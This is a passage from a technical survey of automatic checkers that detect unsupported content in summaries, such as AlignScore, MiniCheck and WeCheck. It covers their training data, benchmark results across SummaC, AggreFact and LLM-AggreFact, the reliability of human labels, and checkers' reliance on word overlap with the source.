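| Entailment, fact verification | Premise or evidence | Hypothesis or claim | Aligned, neutral or contradiction |
| Question answering | Passage | Question with a candidate answer | Aligned if the answer is right |
| Paraphrase detection | Sentence | Possible paraphrase | Aligned or not |
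| Information retrieval | Document | Search query | Aligned if the document answers the query |
| Semantic similarity | Sentence | Another sentence | A score from 0 to 1 |

Summarization is the seventh task, with the document as text a and the summary as text b. The last two rows of the table fit the definition poorly. A search query usually makes no claim that a document could support, and similarity is symmetric, whereas a summary can be aligned with an article without the article being aligned with the summary.

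Since the labels come in three formats, the model has three output layers on top of one shared network, RoBERTa. One layer chooses between two labels, one chooses between three, and one predicts a number. Zha and colleagues train ALIGN's three layers together by minimizing a weighted sum of their losses:

L = L₃/log 3 + L₂/log 2 + L_num

L₃ and L₂ are the cross-entropy losses for three and two labels, and L_num is the squared error of the predicted number. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k labels has a cross-entropy of log k. Dividing by log k gives that model a loss of 1 on both label layers, so the three-label layer doesn't count for more just because it has more labels.

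To score a summary, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 words, ending each at a sentence boundary. Its three-label layer gives each summary sentence a probability of "aligned" for every chunk. As in SummaC's zero-shot rule, AlignScore takes each sentence's highest probability and averages these. RoBERTa's 512-token limit makes some splitting unavoidable, but a 350-word chunk keeps most pronouns near the names they refer to and lets the model combine neighbouring sentences. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) reports that switching SummaC from single sentences to paragraphs made it more accurate and faster on its own benchmark, where most claims draw on several source sentences.

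Larger chunks also reduce computation. For a 560-word, 25-sentence article and a three-sentence summary, SummaC runs its model 75 times, once for each sentence pair, while AlignScore runs its model six times. However, AlignScore still can't combine facts from different chunks to support a claim.

### Cleaning and cutting AlignScore's data

AlignScore used up to 500,000 examples from each dataset and was trained for five days on eight graphics cards. In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) repaired some damage from the conversion and found that training on a tenth of the data then produced a better checker.

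The question-answering data had the worst problems. Many of those datasets list only correct answers, so AlignScore generated wrong ones by hiding the correct answer in the passage and using a T5 language model to fill it in. T5 often produced the correct answer, or nearly so, but the pair was still labeled "not aligned". Wang and colleagues removed generated answers that were too similar to the real one. They also joined each question and answer directly instead of using a model to rewrite them as a statement, because the rewritten statements were often poor.

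They then discarded examples with passages of 512 tokens or more, since truncating them could remove the evidence for the label. Finally, they dropped four datasets that didn't improve the results, including the search-query collection MS MARCO, and kept 20,000 examples from each of the others, which left 452,000 in total.

Their ablation shows how much each change contributed. The scores are AUCs multiplied by 100 and averaged over three benchmarks.

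| Base model | Training | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Entailment data only | 71.6 |
| RoBERTa | AlignScore's 4.7 million pairs | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa | 452,000 cleaned pairs | 84.1 |
| DeBERTa | Entailment data only | 82.1 |
| DeBERTa | 452,000 cleaned pairs | 83.6 |
| DeBERTa | Entailment data, then cleaned pairs | 86.0 |

With RoBERTa, training on AlignScore's data raises the score by 11.6 points over entailment data alone, and cleaning and cutting that data adds another 0.9. This is strong evidence for training on many tasks. However, DeBERTa, a newer network of similar size, reaches 82.1 with entailment data alone, only about a point below AlignScore. The two entailment-only models were trained on somewhat different datasets, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference between them. Still, switching to a better ordinary entailment model achieves a good part of what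 AlignScore gained from millions of converted examples. The cleaned pairs then raise DeBERTa's score by 3.9 points, about a third of the gain RoBERTa got from AlignScore's data.

The title *Less is More* overstates the case a little. DeBERTa did best with 452,000 pairs but RoBERTa did best with 1.6 million, so the right amount of data depends on the model. The ablation also doesn't separate the effect of cleaning the data from that of using less of it.

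Cleaning the training data did not improve how AlignScore handled small changes to names and numbers. Given a source in which Napoleon marries the 18-year-old Archduchess Marie Louise, AlignScore gave 0.99 to a correct claim about her age and 0.97 to the same claim with her name changed to "Mari Louze". It could also be too strict about how numbers were written. A claim that the Blue Ridge Mountains typically reach "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. Wang and colleagues used the language model Mistral-7B to generate altered names and numbers, as well as harmless rewordings of numbers, and added these to the training data. On a test set of altered names, the AUC rose from 64.0 to 84.8.

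That test set probably overstates the benefit because it came from the same generator as the new training examples. On the three benchmarks, the extra examples raised the average only from 86.0 to 86.4. A checker that can't distinguish "Mari Louze" from the correct name will also miss a swap between two people with similar names, though a reader might excuse "Mari Louze" as a spelling mistake.

### A much larger entailment model

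Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, had earlier used only ordinary entailment data, but a much larger model. They fine-tuned a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as AlignScore has, on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool existing models. They gave it the whole source as the premise and the whole generated text as the hypothesis.

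Used this way, a BERT model trained on MultiNLI had done little better than guessing in the FactCC study. The large T5 model matched zero-shot SummaC, with average AUCs of 81.5 and 81.4 on nine datasets. A smaller T5 model with the same training scored 76.8, so size alone added 4.7 points. Both the large model and SummaC scored lower on sources longer than 200 tokens, but the large model's AUC stayed above 82.5 even on sources longer than 500. A strong enough entailment model evidently doesn't need SummaC's splitting, though it takes much more computation.

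According to Hugging Face's *t5 xxl true nli mixture* page, the version that the researchers released was trained on six datasets instead of ANLI: SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, VitaminC, the science-question dataset SciTail and the paraphrase dataset PAWS. A user writes "premise:" followed by the source and "hypothesis:" followed by the claim, and the model outputs "1" for entailment or "0" for no entailment. The probability of "1" can serve as a score.

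PAWS is a useful addition because the sentences in each pair share nearly all their words. In one pair, the first sentence says Tommy Lee produces the tracks and Michael Beinhorn plays the drums, and the second swaps their roles. But PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC are also among the 11 datasets in the TRUE benchmark, so the released model's scores on those three don't show how it handles unfamiliar material. Results for the ANLI version don't automatically apply to the released model either.

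Better data seems to matter less as models grow. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) trained T5 models of three sizes on different entailment datasets and tested them on TRUE. Its synthetic dataset, GNLI, beat MultiNLI by 8.6% with the smallest model, 6.9% with the middle one and 3.0% with the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. Task-specific data still helped at the largest size, where TrueTeacher, a synthetic dataset made for checking factual consistency, gave an average of 88.06%, compared with 85.75% for GNLI.

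### Real errors with uncertain labels

FactCC's training data contained artificial errors, and its labels were mostly reliable because a program had inserted those errors. *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead used real output from summarizers and dialogue systems, along with paraphrase pairs from PAWS, but its labels were less reliable because they came from the predictions of three existing checkers. These were a DeBERTa entailment model, SummaC, and QAFactEval, which generates questions from the summary and compares the answers it gets from the summary and the source.

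The checkers use their scales differently, so a fixed cutoff such as 0.5 would mean something different for each. Wu and colleagues instead rank each checker's scores. The top share of items gets a vote for "consistent" and the bottom share a vote for "inconsistent", while the checker abstains on anything in between. (The shares they report, 75% and 25%, would leave nothing in between.)

A statistical model then combines the votes. It assigns each checker a probability α of being right when it votes, and estimates these probabilities from how often the checkers agree, since no true labels are available. Suppose, with invented figures, that three checkers have α values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and that the first two vote "consistent" and the third "inconsistent". If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the text is consistent is

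(0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.168 / 0.210 = 0.8.

WeCheck, a DeBERTa model with 435 million parameters, learns from the 0.8 itself, so it receives a weaker signal from doubtful examples than from clear ones. The multiplication assumes that the checkers make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful because SummaC and the DeBERTa checker both rely on entailment and probably make some of the same mistakes. Even so, WeCheck's average AUC on nine of TRUE's datasets was 84.8, while the three checkers that supplied its labels scored between 80.0 and 81.4. The statistical model contributed little of this gain, since training on labels made by averaging the three scores gave 83.9.

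FactCC scored 66.7 on the same datasets, but its 18-point gap with WeCheck is a poor measure of how much better real errors are than artificial ones for training. WeCheck also uses a stronger pretrained model and trains on four entailment datasets before it trains on weak labels. Without the entailment stage, its average fell to 68.5, and its score on summaries was 67.8, below FactCC's 70.6. Entailment training alone gave an average of 80.3. Adding the weakly labeled real outputs raised that by 4.5 points, but they were not much use without the entailment training.

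The kind of output used for training mattered too. Training on summaries alone raised the average from 80.3 to 84.6, but training on dialogue alone lowered it to 77.8, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the weak systems that wrote the dialogue. The largest gain, from 73.5 to 83.0, was on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled. These resembled part of WeCheck's training data, which included another summarizer's summaries of BBC articles.

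### MiniCheck's synthetic documents

Tang and colleagues thought that checkers were still failing on sentences that contain several facts and on facts that depend on several source sentences. In their example, a summary sentence says that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, an expert says "Weather, I understand" and then tells the airlines to sort out their labour problems. The expert disagrees only about labour, so the summary sentence is unsupported, although most of it is right.

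Existing entailment datasets have few such cases, and hand-labelled errors from real systems are so scarce that researchers mostly save them for testing. Tang and colleagues therefore generated their own training examples in two ways.

Their first procedure starts with a claim that a person wrote and generates documents to go with it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact together but not individually.
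3. GPT-4 writes a news-style passage that includes all these sentences without stating the conclusions. This passage supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further passages, each time leaving out one sentence. Each of these should fail to support one fact.
5. GPT-3.5 combines the facts into every possible smaller claim, and each smaller claim gets a label for each passage.

One claim, from Wikipedia, is that more than 5,000 migrants from a caravan were sheltering in Tijuana's stadium, which has room for 3,000. According to the first passage, a renovation doubled the stadium's capacity from 1,500, but the figure 3,000 does not appear.

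| Passage | Over 5,000 were staying there | It holds 3,000 | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the information | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Leaves out the doubling | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Leaves out the number of people | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Leaves out the old capacity | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

FactCC's generator corrupts the claim and leaves the source unchanged, so a classifier can learn to spot claims that look corrupted. Here the source changes instead, so the classifier can't rely on the claim alone, because the same words are supported in one row and unsupported in the next. It also can't rely on finding "3,000" in the passage.

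Leaving out a sentence was meant to produce a passage that no longer supported the claim, but in 53% of cases the new passage still did. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to find and discard these passages.

The second procedure starts with real news articles, so that the model also trains on text written by people. Tang and colleagues split each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 writes a one-sentence summary of each. They then delete the chunk's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary still have support. They also test each summary against the article's other two chunks, which may support it in different words. According to one summary, delays to films could cost cinemas $500 million. To check that figure against the summary's own chunk, the reader has to add "perhaps $400 million" for three big films to "$100 million or more" for the smaller ones.

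One procedure produced about 7,000 synthetic examples from roughly 400 Wikipedia claims, and the other produced about 7,000 from roughly 300 news articles. Tang and colleagues used them to train three models. One continues AlignScore's training on these 14,000 examples. The other two start from DeBERTa and Flan-T5 and train on the same examples plus 21,000 from ANLI that earlier models had got wrong. The costs below are for checking about 13,000 claims, at $0.80 per hour for a graphics card or at the provider's prices for GPT-4.

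| Checker | Parameters | Fine-tuning examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | 60 million | 371,000 | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | $0.20 |
| T5 entailment model | 11 billion | 1.7 million | $7.39 |
| MiniCheck, from AlignScore | 355 million | 14,000 more | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 355 million | 35,000 | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 770 million | 35,000 | $0.24 |
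| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | – | – | $107 |

The Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck came within a percentage point of GPT-4's balanced accuracy at less than 1/400 of the cost. Both the prices and the GPT-4 model are now out of date, and the cost comparison leaves out the cost of generating the training data with GPT-4.

### How much the synthetic examples contributed

Tang and colleagues retrained the Flan-T5 version without parts of its data. Its average balanced accuracy was 74.7% with all the data, 72.7% without the examples from the first procedure, and 71.5% without those from the second. With neither set, leaving only the ANLI examples, it was 59.9%. Either set of 7,000 examples therefore provides most of the benefit, and adding the other raises accuracy by another two or three points.

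The 14.8-point drop, like the other figures here, was measured with a fixed cutoff of 0.5. When Tang and colleagues tuned the cutoff for each dataset, the ANLI-only model rose to 69.1% and the full model to 75.1%, narrowing the gap to 6 points. So the synthetic data made the model better at separating supported from unsupported claims, and it also shifted the scores so that 0.5 became a sensible cutoff. The shift is useful to anyone without labelled examples for tuning, but it doesn't mean that the model understands the text better.

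AlignScore shows the same effect, but smaller. Training on 14,000 extra examples, less than 0.3% of what it had already trained on, raised its average from 70.4% to 72.7% with the fixed cutoff and from 72.2% to 73.7% with tuned cutoffs. This is the clearest evidence that the synthetic data helps, because the network and its earlier training stayed the same.

Simpler ways of getting difficult examples from GPT-4 didn't work as well. In one, Tang and colleagues had it write a supporting article for each claim in one go and then edit the article so that it no longer fully supported the claim. In the other, they had it insert small errors into correct summaries, which is FactCC's idea with GPT-4 writing the errors. Models trained on these sets did poorly on held-out examples from the full procedures, and the one trained on inserted errors did worse than guessing on the kind of example in the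 Tijuana table. The comparison favours the full procedures, because the held-out examples test exactly what those procedures teach, but the result suggests that a model trained to spot altered summaries doesn't learn to combine evidence.

The synthetic labels are far from perfect. Three of the researchers relabelled 40 examples from each procedure and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched the agreed labels 80% of the time for the first procedure and 78% for the second. Before discussion, the researchers' individual labels matched them 85% and 88% of the time on average. Some mismatches were matters of judgement. In one example, the claim is that a woman lived with a man in a Scottish village and later married him there, but the passage mentions the village only as their home after the wedding.

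If MiniCheck has learned to check every fact in a sentence, splitting the sentence into separate facts beforehand should no longer help. Splitting lowered the Flan-T5 version's average by 1.4 points, but raised AlignScore's by 1.1 and zero-shot SummaC's by 1.2. The other two MiniCheck models, built on AlignScore and DeBERTa, still gained 0.5 and 0.1 points. Splitting also multiplies the number of checks by two to four, so Tang and colleagues advise against it unless it clearly improves accuracy. It does show the user which part of the sentence failed, a benefit their figures don't measure.

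## How well do the checkers detect unsupported content?

In 2021, the best checker had an average balanced accuracy of about 74% on six sets of news summaries. On CNN/DailyMail articles, checkers of that generation scored about ten points lower on summaries from newer systems than on summaries from older systems. By November 2026, the best checkers reached about 79.5% on a broader benchmark. On that benchmark, a general-purpose language model with a single prompt seems to do as well as specialized models. Some of the human labels are wrong and others are debatable, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 20 points is due to checker errors.

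### The SummaC benchmark

Laban and colleagues built the SummaC benchmark from the six largest collections of labelled summaries then available. Four contain summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, XSumFaith contains the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled, and FRANK contains both kinds. The last four columns give balanced accuracy in percent, with a cutoff tuned separately for each dataset.

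| Dataset | Test summaries | Consistent | Annotator agreement | Entailment, whole article | FactCC | QuestEval | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 400 | 49.8% | 0.65 | 57.6 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 64.7 |
| XSumFaith | 1,250 | 10.2% | 0.80 | 57.5 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Polytope | 634 | 6.6% | – | 61.0 | 61.0 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| FactCC | 503 | 85.0% | – | 61.3 | 75.9 | 66.6 | 89.5 |
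| SummEval | 850 | 90.6% | 0.70 | 66.6 | 60.1 | 72.5 | 81.7 |
| FRANK | 1,575 | 33.2% | 0.53 | 63.6 | 59.4 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| **Average** | | | | **61.3** | **62.8** | **69.4** | **74.4** |

These checkers are all out of date, but the table shows how much an average can depend on one dataset. FactCC's average is 1.5 points higher than the entailment model's, but it would be a point lower without FactCC's own test set. Leaving out that set also reduces SummaC-Conv's lead over QuestEval from 5 points to 1.5. QuestEval writes questions from both texts and compares the answers. SummaC-Conv had some advantage on the FactCC set, since it learned its weights from FactCC's artificial errors and Laban and colleagues tuned its settings on FactCC data. But zero-shot SummaC had no such training and still scored 83.8% there. SummaC-Conv is also about 19 times as fast as QuestEval.

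SummaC-Conv scores only 62.7% on Polytope, and the labels may be part of the reason. Polytope's annotators marked omissions as well as false statements, and Laban and colleagues counted both as inconsistencies. An entailment model can't detect omissions, because a summary can leave out an article's main point and still be fully supported. The cutoff is another likely cause, because there were few consistent summaries to tune it on. Only about 42 of the 634 test summaries are consistent, and the validation half has about as few.

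*AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares its checker with others on the same six datasets using AUC, which avoids the cutoff problem. The AlignScore checker's average AUC, multiplied by 100, was 88.6, against 81.0 for SummaC-Conv and 84.6 for UniEval, the best of the other checkers. A version of AlignScore with about a third of the parameters still scored 87.4. ROUGE-2, which only counts shared word pairs, scored 78.1. These figures are not comparable with the balanced accuracies in the table. On Polytope, for example, zero-shot SummaC has an AUC of 87.5 but a balanced accuracy of 62.0%, because it ranked the summaries well but its cutoff was badly placed.

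The TRUE benchmark (2022) has 11 datasets covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrase. *TRUE* recommends reporting AUC instead of correlation with human ratings, because AUC is easier to interpret and act on. Large entailment models and question-answering checkers did best, and combining the two did better still. TRUE and SummaC are not fully independent evidence, because three of the five summarization datasets that *TrueTeacher* (2023) lists for TRUE (the BBC summaries, SummEval and FRANK) are also in SummaC.

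### Summaries from newer systems

Many of the labelled summaries came from summarizers that were already obsolete. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, therefore combined nine labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the system that wrote them. The old systems predate Transformers, the middle ones are early Transformers, and the new ones are BART, PEGASUS and T5, which were among the strongest summarizers of the time. Old systems wrote 2,166 of the 3,100 CNN/DailyMail test summaries, so any overall score mostly reflects how well checkers do on old systems' summaries.

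| Checker | CNN/DailyMail, old | CNN/DailyMail, middle | CNN/DailyMail, new | BBC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.0 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 65.9 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no prompt | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 62.6 |

Balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail fell by about ten points on average from the old group of summarizers to the new one. Tang and colleagues explain that old summarizers made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, while newer ones make subtler errors. QAFactEval, which had the highest score on old summaries, lost almost 19 points on the new ones. Scores on BBC summaries did not show this decline, and some checkers did better on the new group. DAE, which checks grammatical links between words and was trained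 on human labels of BBC summaries, had the best BBC score.

All the trained checkers' scores in this table use a separate cutoff for each dataset and each group of summarizers. When Tang and colleagues gave each checker a single cutoff, SummaC-Conv's score on the new CNN/DailyMail summaries fell from 70.3% to 61.0%, while QuestEval's rose from 63.7% to 70.2%. The change in cutoffs can't explain all of the difference, because ChatGPT's yes-or-no prompt doesn't need a cutoff and its score still fell from 66.2% to 56.3%. Presumably the two comparisons also average over the datasets differently. The ranking of the trained checkers on these summaries is mostly undecided, because the 95% intervals extend three or four points either side of each score.

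The best cutoffs were consistently higher for CNN/DailyMail summaries than for BBC summaries. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay close to the article, so even a small departure may be an error. BBC summaries reword so much that even correct ones get low scores. Using one cutoff for a mixture of the two styles will probably give poor results on at least one of them.

### Benchmarks for language models' own output

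BART and T5 also soon became outdated, and researchers needed tests suited to large language models. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) found that these models matched specialized checkers on simple tests but did much worse on harder ones. Its SummEdits benchmark costs less per example than earlier benchmarks and covers ten domains, whereas SummaC covers only news. GPT-4 scored highest, 8% below estimated human performance, but that result is more than three years old and is weak evidence about current models.

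*FaithBench* (2024) collects summaries by ten language models from eight families. Because people differ over what counts as a hallucination, its annotators could choose "questionable" or "benign" as well as "consistent" and "hallucinated". Detectors reached only around 50% accuracy, partly because of how the articles were chosen. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that the 75 articles, with ten summaries each, are ones on which existing detectors had often disagreed. When two detectors disagree about a summary, at least one is wrong, so this selection guarantees a high error rate among the detectors used to make it.

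The same 2025 paper tested FaithJudge, a judging method, on FaithBench with several language models. Balanced accuracy ranged from 60.8% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to 84.0% with o3-mini-high, a reasoning model. GPT-4o reached 79.5%, and a majority vote of three models that included it reached 80.7%. The rise from 50% to 84% probably reflects some real progress, but a new judge can also score higher simply because nobody used it to pick the articles.

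Checkers are now commonly compared on LLM-AggreFact. *MiniCheck* introduced it with ten datasets, and it now has 11, with 29,320 test claims. People labelled all the claims, and nobody inserted errors into them. Only four of the datasets consist entirely of summaries: the two new groups from AggreFact and TofuEval's summaries of interviews and meetings. The rest include answers based on retrieved documents, Wikipedia sentences with their citations, and the reasoning steps that Jacovi and colleagues labelled. The overall score is the plain average of the 11 balanced accuracies, so the 358 Wikipedia claims count as much as the 16,371 claims from RAGTruth, which includes both answers and summaries.

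### Trained and prompted checkers in 2026

In 2024, the small MiniCheck model and GPT-4 both scored about 75% on LLM-AggreFact. A larger trained checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, then took the lead. It was trained on synthetic data from the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and outperformed much bigger models, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. In *HalluGuard* (2025), the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 77.6%.

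*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the standings as of 15 November 2026. The top five published systems are all "decision models", with averages from 78.5% to 79.5%. These models return a probability for each allowed answer to a closed question instead of generating text, and they aren't limited to fact-checking. Hobbs and Hinson also tested their own product, which breaks each claim into parts and puts the parts to two decision models. Unless both confidently find the claim supported, the product then asks a general-purpose frontier model. The frontier model's own score comes from a sample of 2,992 claims.

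| System | CNN/DailyMail | BBC | Interviews | Meetings | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 69.1 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 82.2 | 77.6 |
| nimble-v4-max, decision model | 67.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 82.4 | 79.5 |
| Clef, decision model | 67.3 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 81.1 | 79.0 |
| Frontier model, prompted (sample) | 75.0 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 82.0 | 79.6 |
| GauntletScore, combination | 76.5 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 79.5 |

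The differences among the 2026 averages are too small to matter. GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, and its lead over the frontier model on the sampled claims was 0.37 points, well within the noise. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, and they don't identify the three models inside it, so nobody else can repeat the run. They did freeze the system before testing, and they released its answer to every claim so others can check the score. The public test labels could have been in any of the models' training data.

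Progress on summaries has been slower than the overall average suggests. On the four summary datasets, Qwen3-32B averages 74.9% and nimble-v4-max 75.5%. On CNN/DailyMail, the six leading published systems score between 63.9% and 67.8%, no improvement on QuestEval's 70.2% on essentially the same summaries with a tuned cutoff. Only 57 of the 558 summaries in that set are unsupported, so catching or missing one of them moves a checker's score by almost a point. The BBC set is better balanced, and the gain there looks real, with the six leading systems scoring between 75.5% and 78.6%, compared with DAE's 70.2% under a single cutoff.

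Systems with similar averages can make quite different errors. On the sample, the two decision models inside GauntletScore each kept about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. The frontier model kept 79.7% and caught 79.5%. Moving the cutoff would probably give one system error rates similar to the other's, so the choice should depend on whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm.

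False alarms are a serious problem when errors are rare. In RAGTruth, 15,102 claims are supported and 1,269 are not. One of the decision models catches 78.9% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 7.3% of the supported ones, giving about 1,000 correct flags and 1,100 false ones. GauntletScore catches 90.8% but wrongly flags 15.1%, giving about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false ones. GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy (87.8% against 85.8%), but two-thirds of its flags are wrong, compared with about half of the decision model's. A reviewer who has to follow up every flag might well prefer the decision model.

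Small trained checkers can still be much cheaper to run. *FaithLens* (2025) describes a trained detector that cost the least of the systems compared on about 1,200 examples, and claims it was also the most accurate. Small models can also save money without special training. Hobbs and Hinson cite a 2026 study in which a panel of ten small open models scored about 2.9 points lower in balanced accuracy than a frontier judge on eight benchmarks, at about 1/64 of the price. In another study they cite, a decision model and a frontier model were statistically tied on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims but made different mistakes.

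GauntletScore sends only the difficult claims to the expensive frontier model. Its two decision models settled 5,911 claims by themselves and got 98.7% of them right. But those were only a fifth of the total, so the frontier model still had to check the rest. Hobbs and Hinson had tuned this configuration for accuracy, and a looser confidence requirement would save more.

### How reliable are the labels?

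Agreement between annotators varies a lot across the summary datasets. Tang and colleagues list chance-corrected agreement of 0.80 for the BBC summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues' trained annotators. Crowdworkers reached 0.53 on FRANK, and only 0.34 and 0.51 on the BBC and CNN/DailyMail parts of another dataset. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, since two experts who labelled individual words in a further dataset reached only 0.35 and 0.45. In *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, two language-processing researchers reached 0.82 to 1.00, depending on the type of error. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some annotators marked words and others judged whole sentences or summaries.

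Different projects can also label the same summary differently. While removing duplicates from AggreFact, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries with conflicting labels, 98 of them in both FRANK and XSumFaith. They resolved all 100 conflicts themselves, so AggreFact's labels for those summaries reflect their own judgment.

Some apparent checker errors are label errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 80 TRUE examples that the three best checkers all got wrong, which found that 35 were mislabelled. That share can't be generalized to all of TRUE, because examples that all three checkers get wrong are the most likely to be mislabelled. A broader audit of LLM-AggreFact and HoVer (a dataset of claims that take several steps to check), cited in *FaithLens*, found 6.6% of examples mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous.

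When a dataset has few unsupported summaries, a few wrong labels can greatly lower a checker's measured accuracy. As a hypothetical example, suppose 15 of the 57 CNN/DailyMail summaries labeled "unsupported" in LLM-AggreFact were actually supported. A perfect checker would pass those 15, so it would appear to catch only 42 of the 57 (74%). Its balanced accuracy would be 87%, even though less than 3% of the dataset was mislabeled.

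Correcting labels can therefore change the results, and *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) cites earlier work in which new human labels changed them substantially. The *DeepFact* (2026) benchmark contains 944 claims from long research reports, which are harder to verify than news summaries. Three rounds of auditing raised the accuracy of the experts' labels from 60.8% after the first round of labeling to 90.9%, and took about a third of the experts' total effort.

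### Do annotators average?

By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators often accept a summary when most of it is right. They had five open language models judge each summary sentence separately in four benchmarks. For each model, they scored a summary by either the minimum of its sentence judgements, which follows the usual definition, or the mean, and measured which score matched the human label more closely.

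On two of the benchmarks, HaluEval and the LLM-AggreFact data from outside CNN/DailyMail, the mean correlated better with the labels than the minimum did for all five models. With Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five, the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum on HaluEval's 20,000 summaries, and 0.24 and 0.19 on the LLM-AggreFact data. On the other two benchmarks, the CNN/DailyMail summaries and a collection of longer summaries called DiverSumm, the mean did better for only three of the five models.

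The pattern could arise even if annotators were perfectly strict, because the model's mistakes distort the minimum more than the average. A model that wrongly rejects 10% of supported sentences will reject at least one sentence in 27% of flawless three-sentence summaries. Zhang and colleagues prove that the pattern indicates averaging if the model's error rate is below a limit, which is 17.5% for the CNN/DailyMail summaries. They compared five models with manual labels for 492 sentences, and all five were below the limit on every benchmark. The check covers only 25 summaries per benchmark, but it suggests that model error is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

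All five models faulted the same 2% of summaries labelled "faithful" in CNN/DailyMail, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in the rest of LLM-AggreFact. To check whether the labels had missed errors, an annotator reread a sample of the sentences that all five models had rejected and confirmed 61 of 78 as unsupported. In HaluEval, many of the errors were website boilerplate that had leaked into the summaries, so we can learn little from them about how people weigh one false sentence against several true ones.

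If labels follow the average across a summary's sentences, checkers that also average have an advantage. SummaC scored higher when it averaged its sentence scores than when it took the lowest one. Some of that difference may come from annotators who overlooked or forgave a single bad sentence. The rest may arise because the lowest score is more sensitive to the entailment model's mistakes. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

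Gharsallah and colleagues designed a test of whether scores reflect how much of an answer is wrong. They took 100 questions with reference answers and used a language model to write five versions of each answer, from a correct paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. In one example, the first altered version moves the Declaration of Independence from July to August 1776, and the last also has the colonies escaping Spanish rule. A good score should fall steadily across the versions, giving a correlation near −1 between score and version number.

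The scores of six prompted judges had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. Pipelines that split the answer into claims and check each one did better. A pipeline built on GPT-4o-mini reached −0.87, and two that used an ordinary entailment model for the checking reached −0.82 and −0.83. The experiments date from 2025 and the largest judge was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, so they don't cover current frontier models. They also compared answers with a reference answer, not summaries with a source.

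The test suits the pipelines because they count correct claims and each new version contains fewer of them. A judge that applied the strict rule perfectly, giving 1 to the correct version and 0 to the other four, would have a correlation of only −0.71. Most of the judges came close to that or slightly exceeded it, so their correlations alone don't show that they missed errors.

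## How much of a checker's score is word overlap with the source?

Word overlap with the source accounts for a large part of the older checkers' scores. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, the length of the passages a summary copies explains about a third of the variation in FactCC's rankings and more than half in DAE's. Counting shared word pairs works nearly as well as SummaC on SummaC's own benchmark. AlignScore and MiniCheck do clearly better than surface features alone. Prompted language models are the least affected by changes in wording, but they sometimes rely on their own knowledge instead of the source. Some dependence on overlap is reasonable, because a summary that copies its source is usually faithful to it.

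A checker that relies too heavily on overlap accepts false claims that reuse the source's words and rejects faithful claims that use other words. In the Italian earthquake example, "The quake north of Lucca killed almost 300 people" takes nearly all its words from the news item but merges two earthquakes. "No one is known to have been hurt" is a fair restatement of the item but shares hardly any words with it.

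### How entailment models learn the shortcut

An entailment model learns whatever predicts the labels in its training data, and word overlap predicts them well. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for MultiNLI training pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and doesn't in 261, so a model that always answered "entailment" would be right on 89% of them. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can get these right by learning a separate shortcut about negation.

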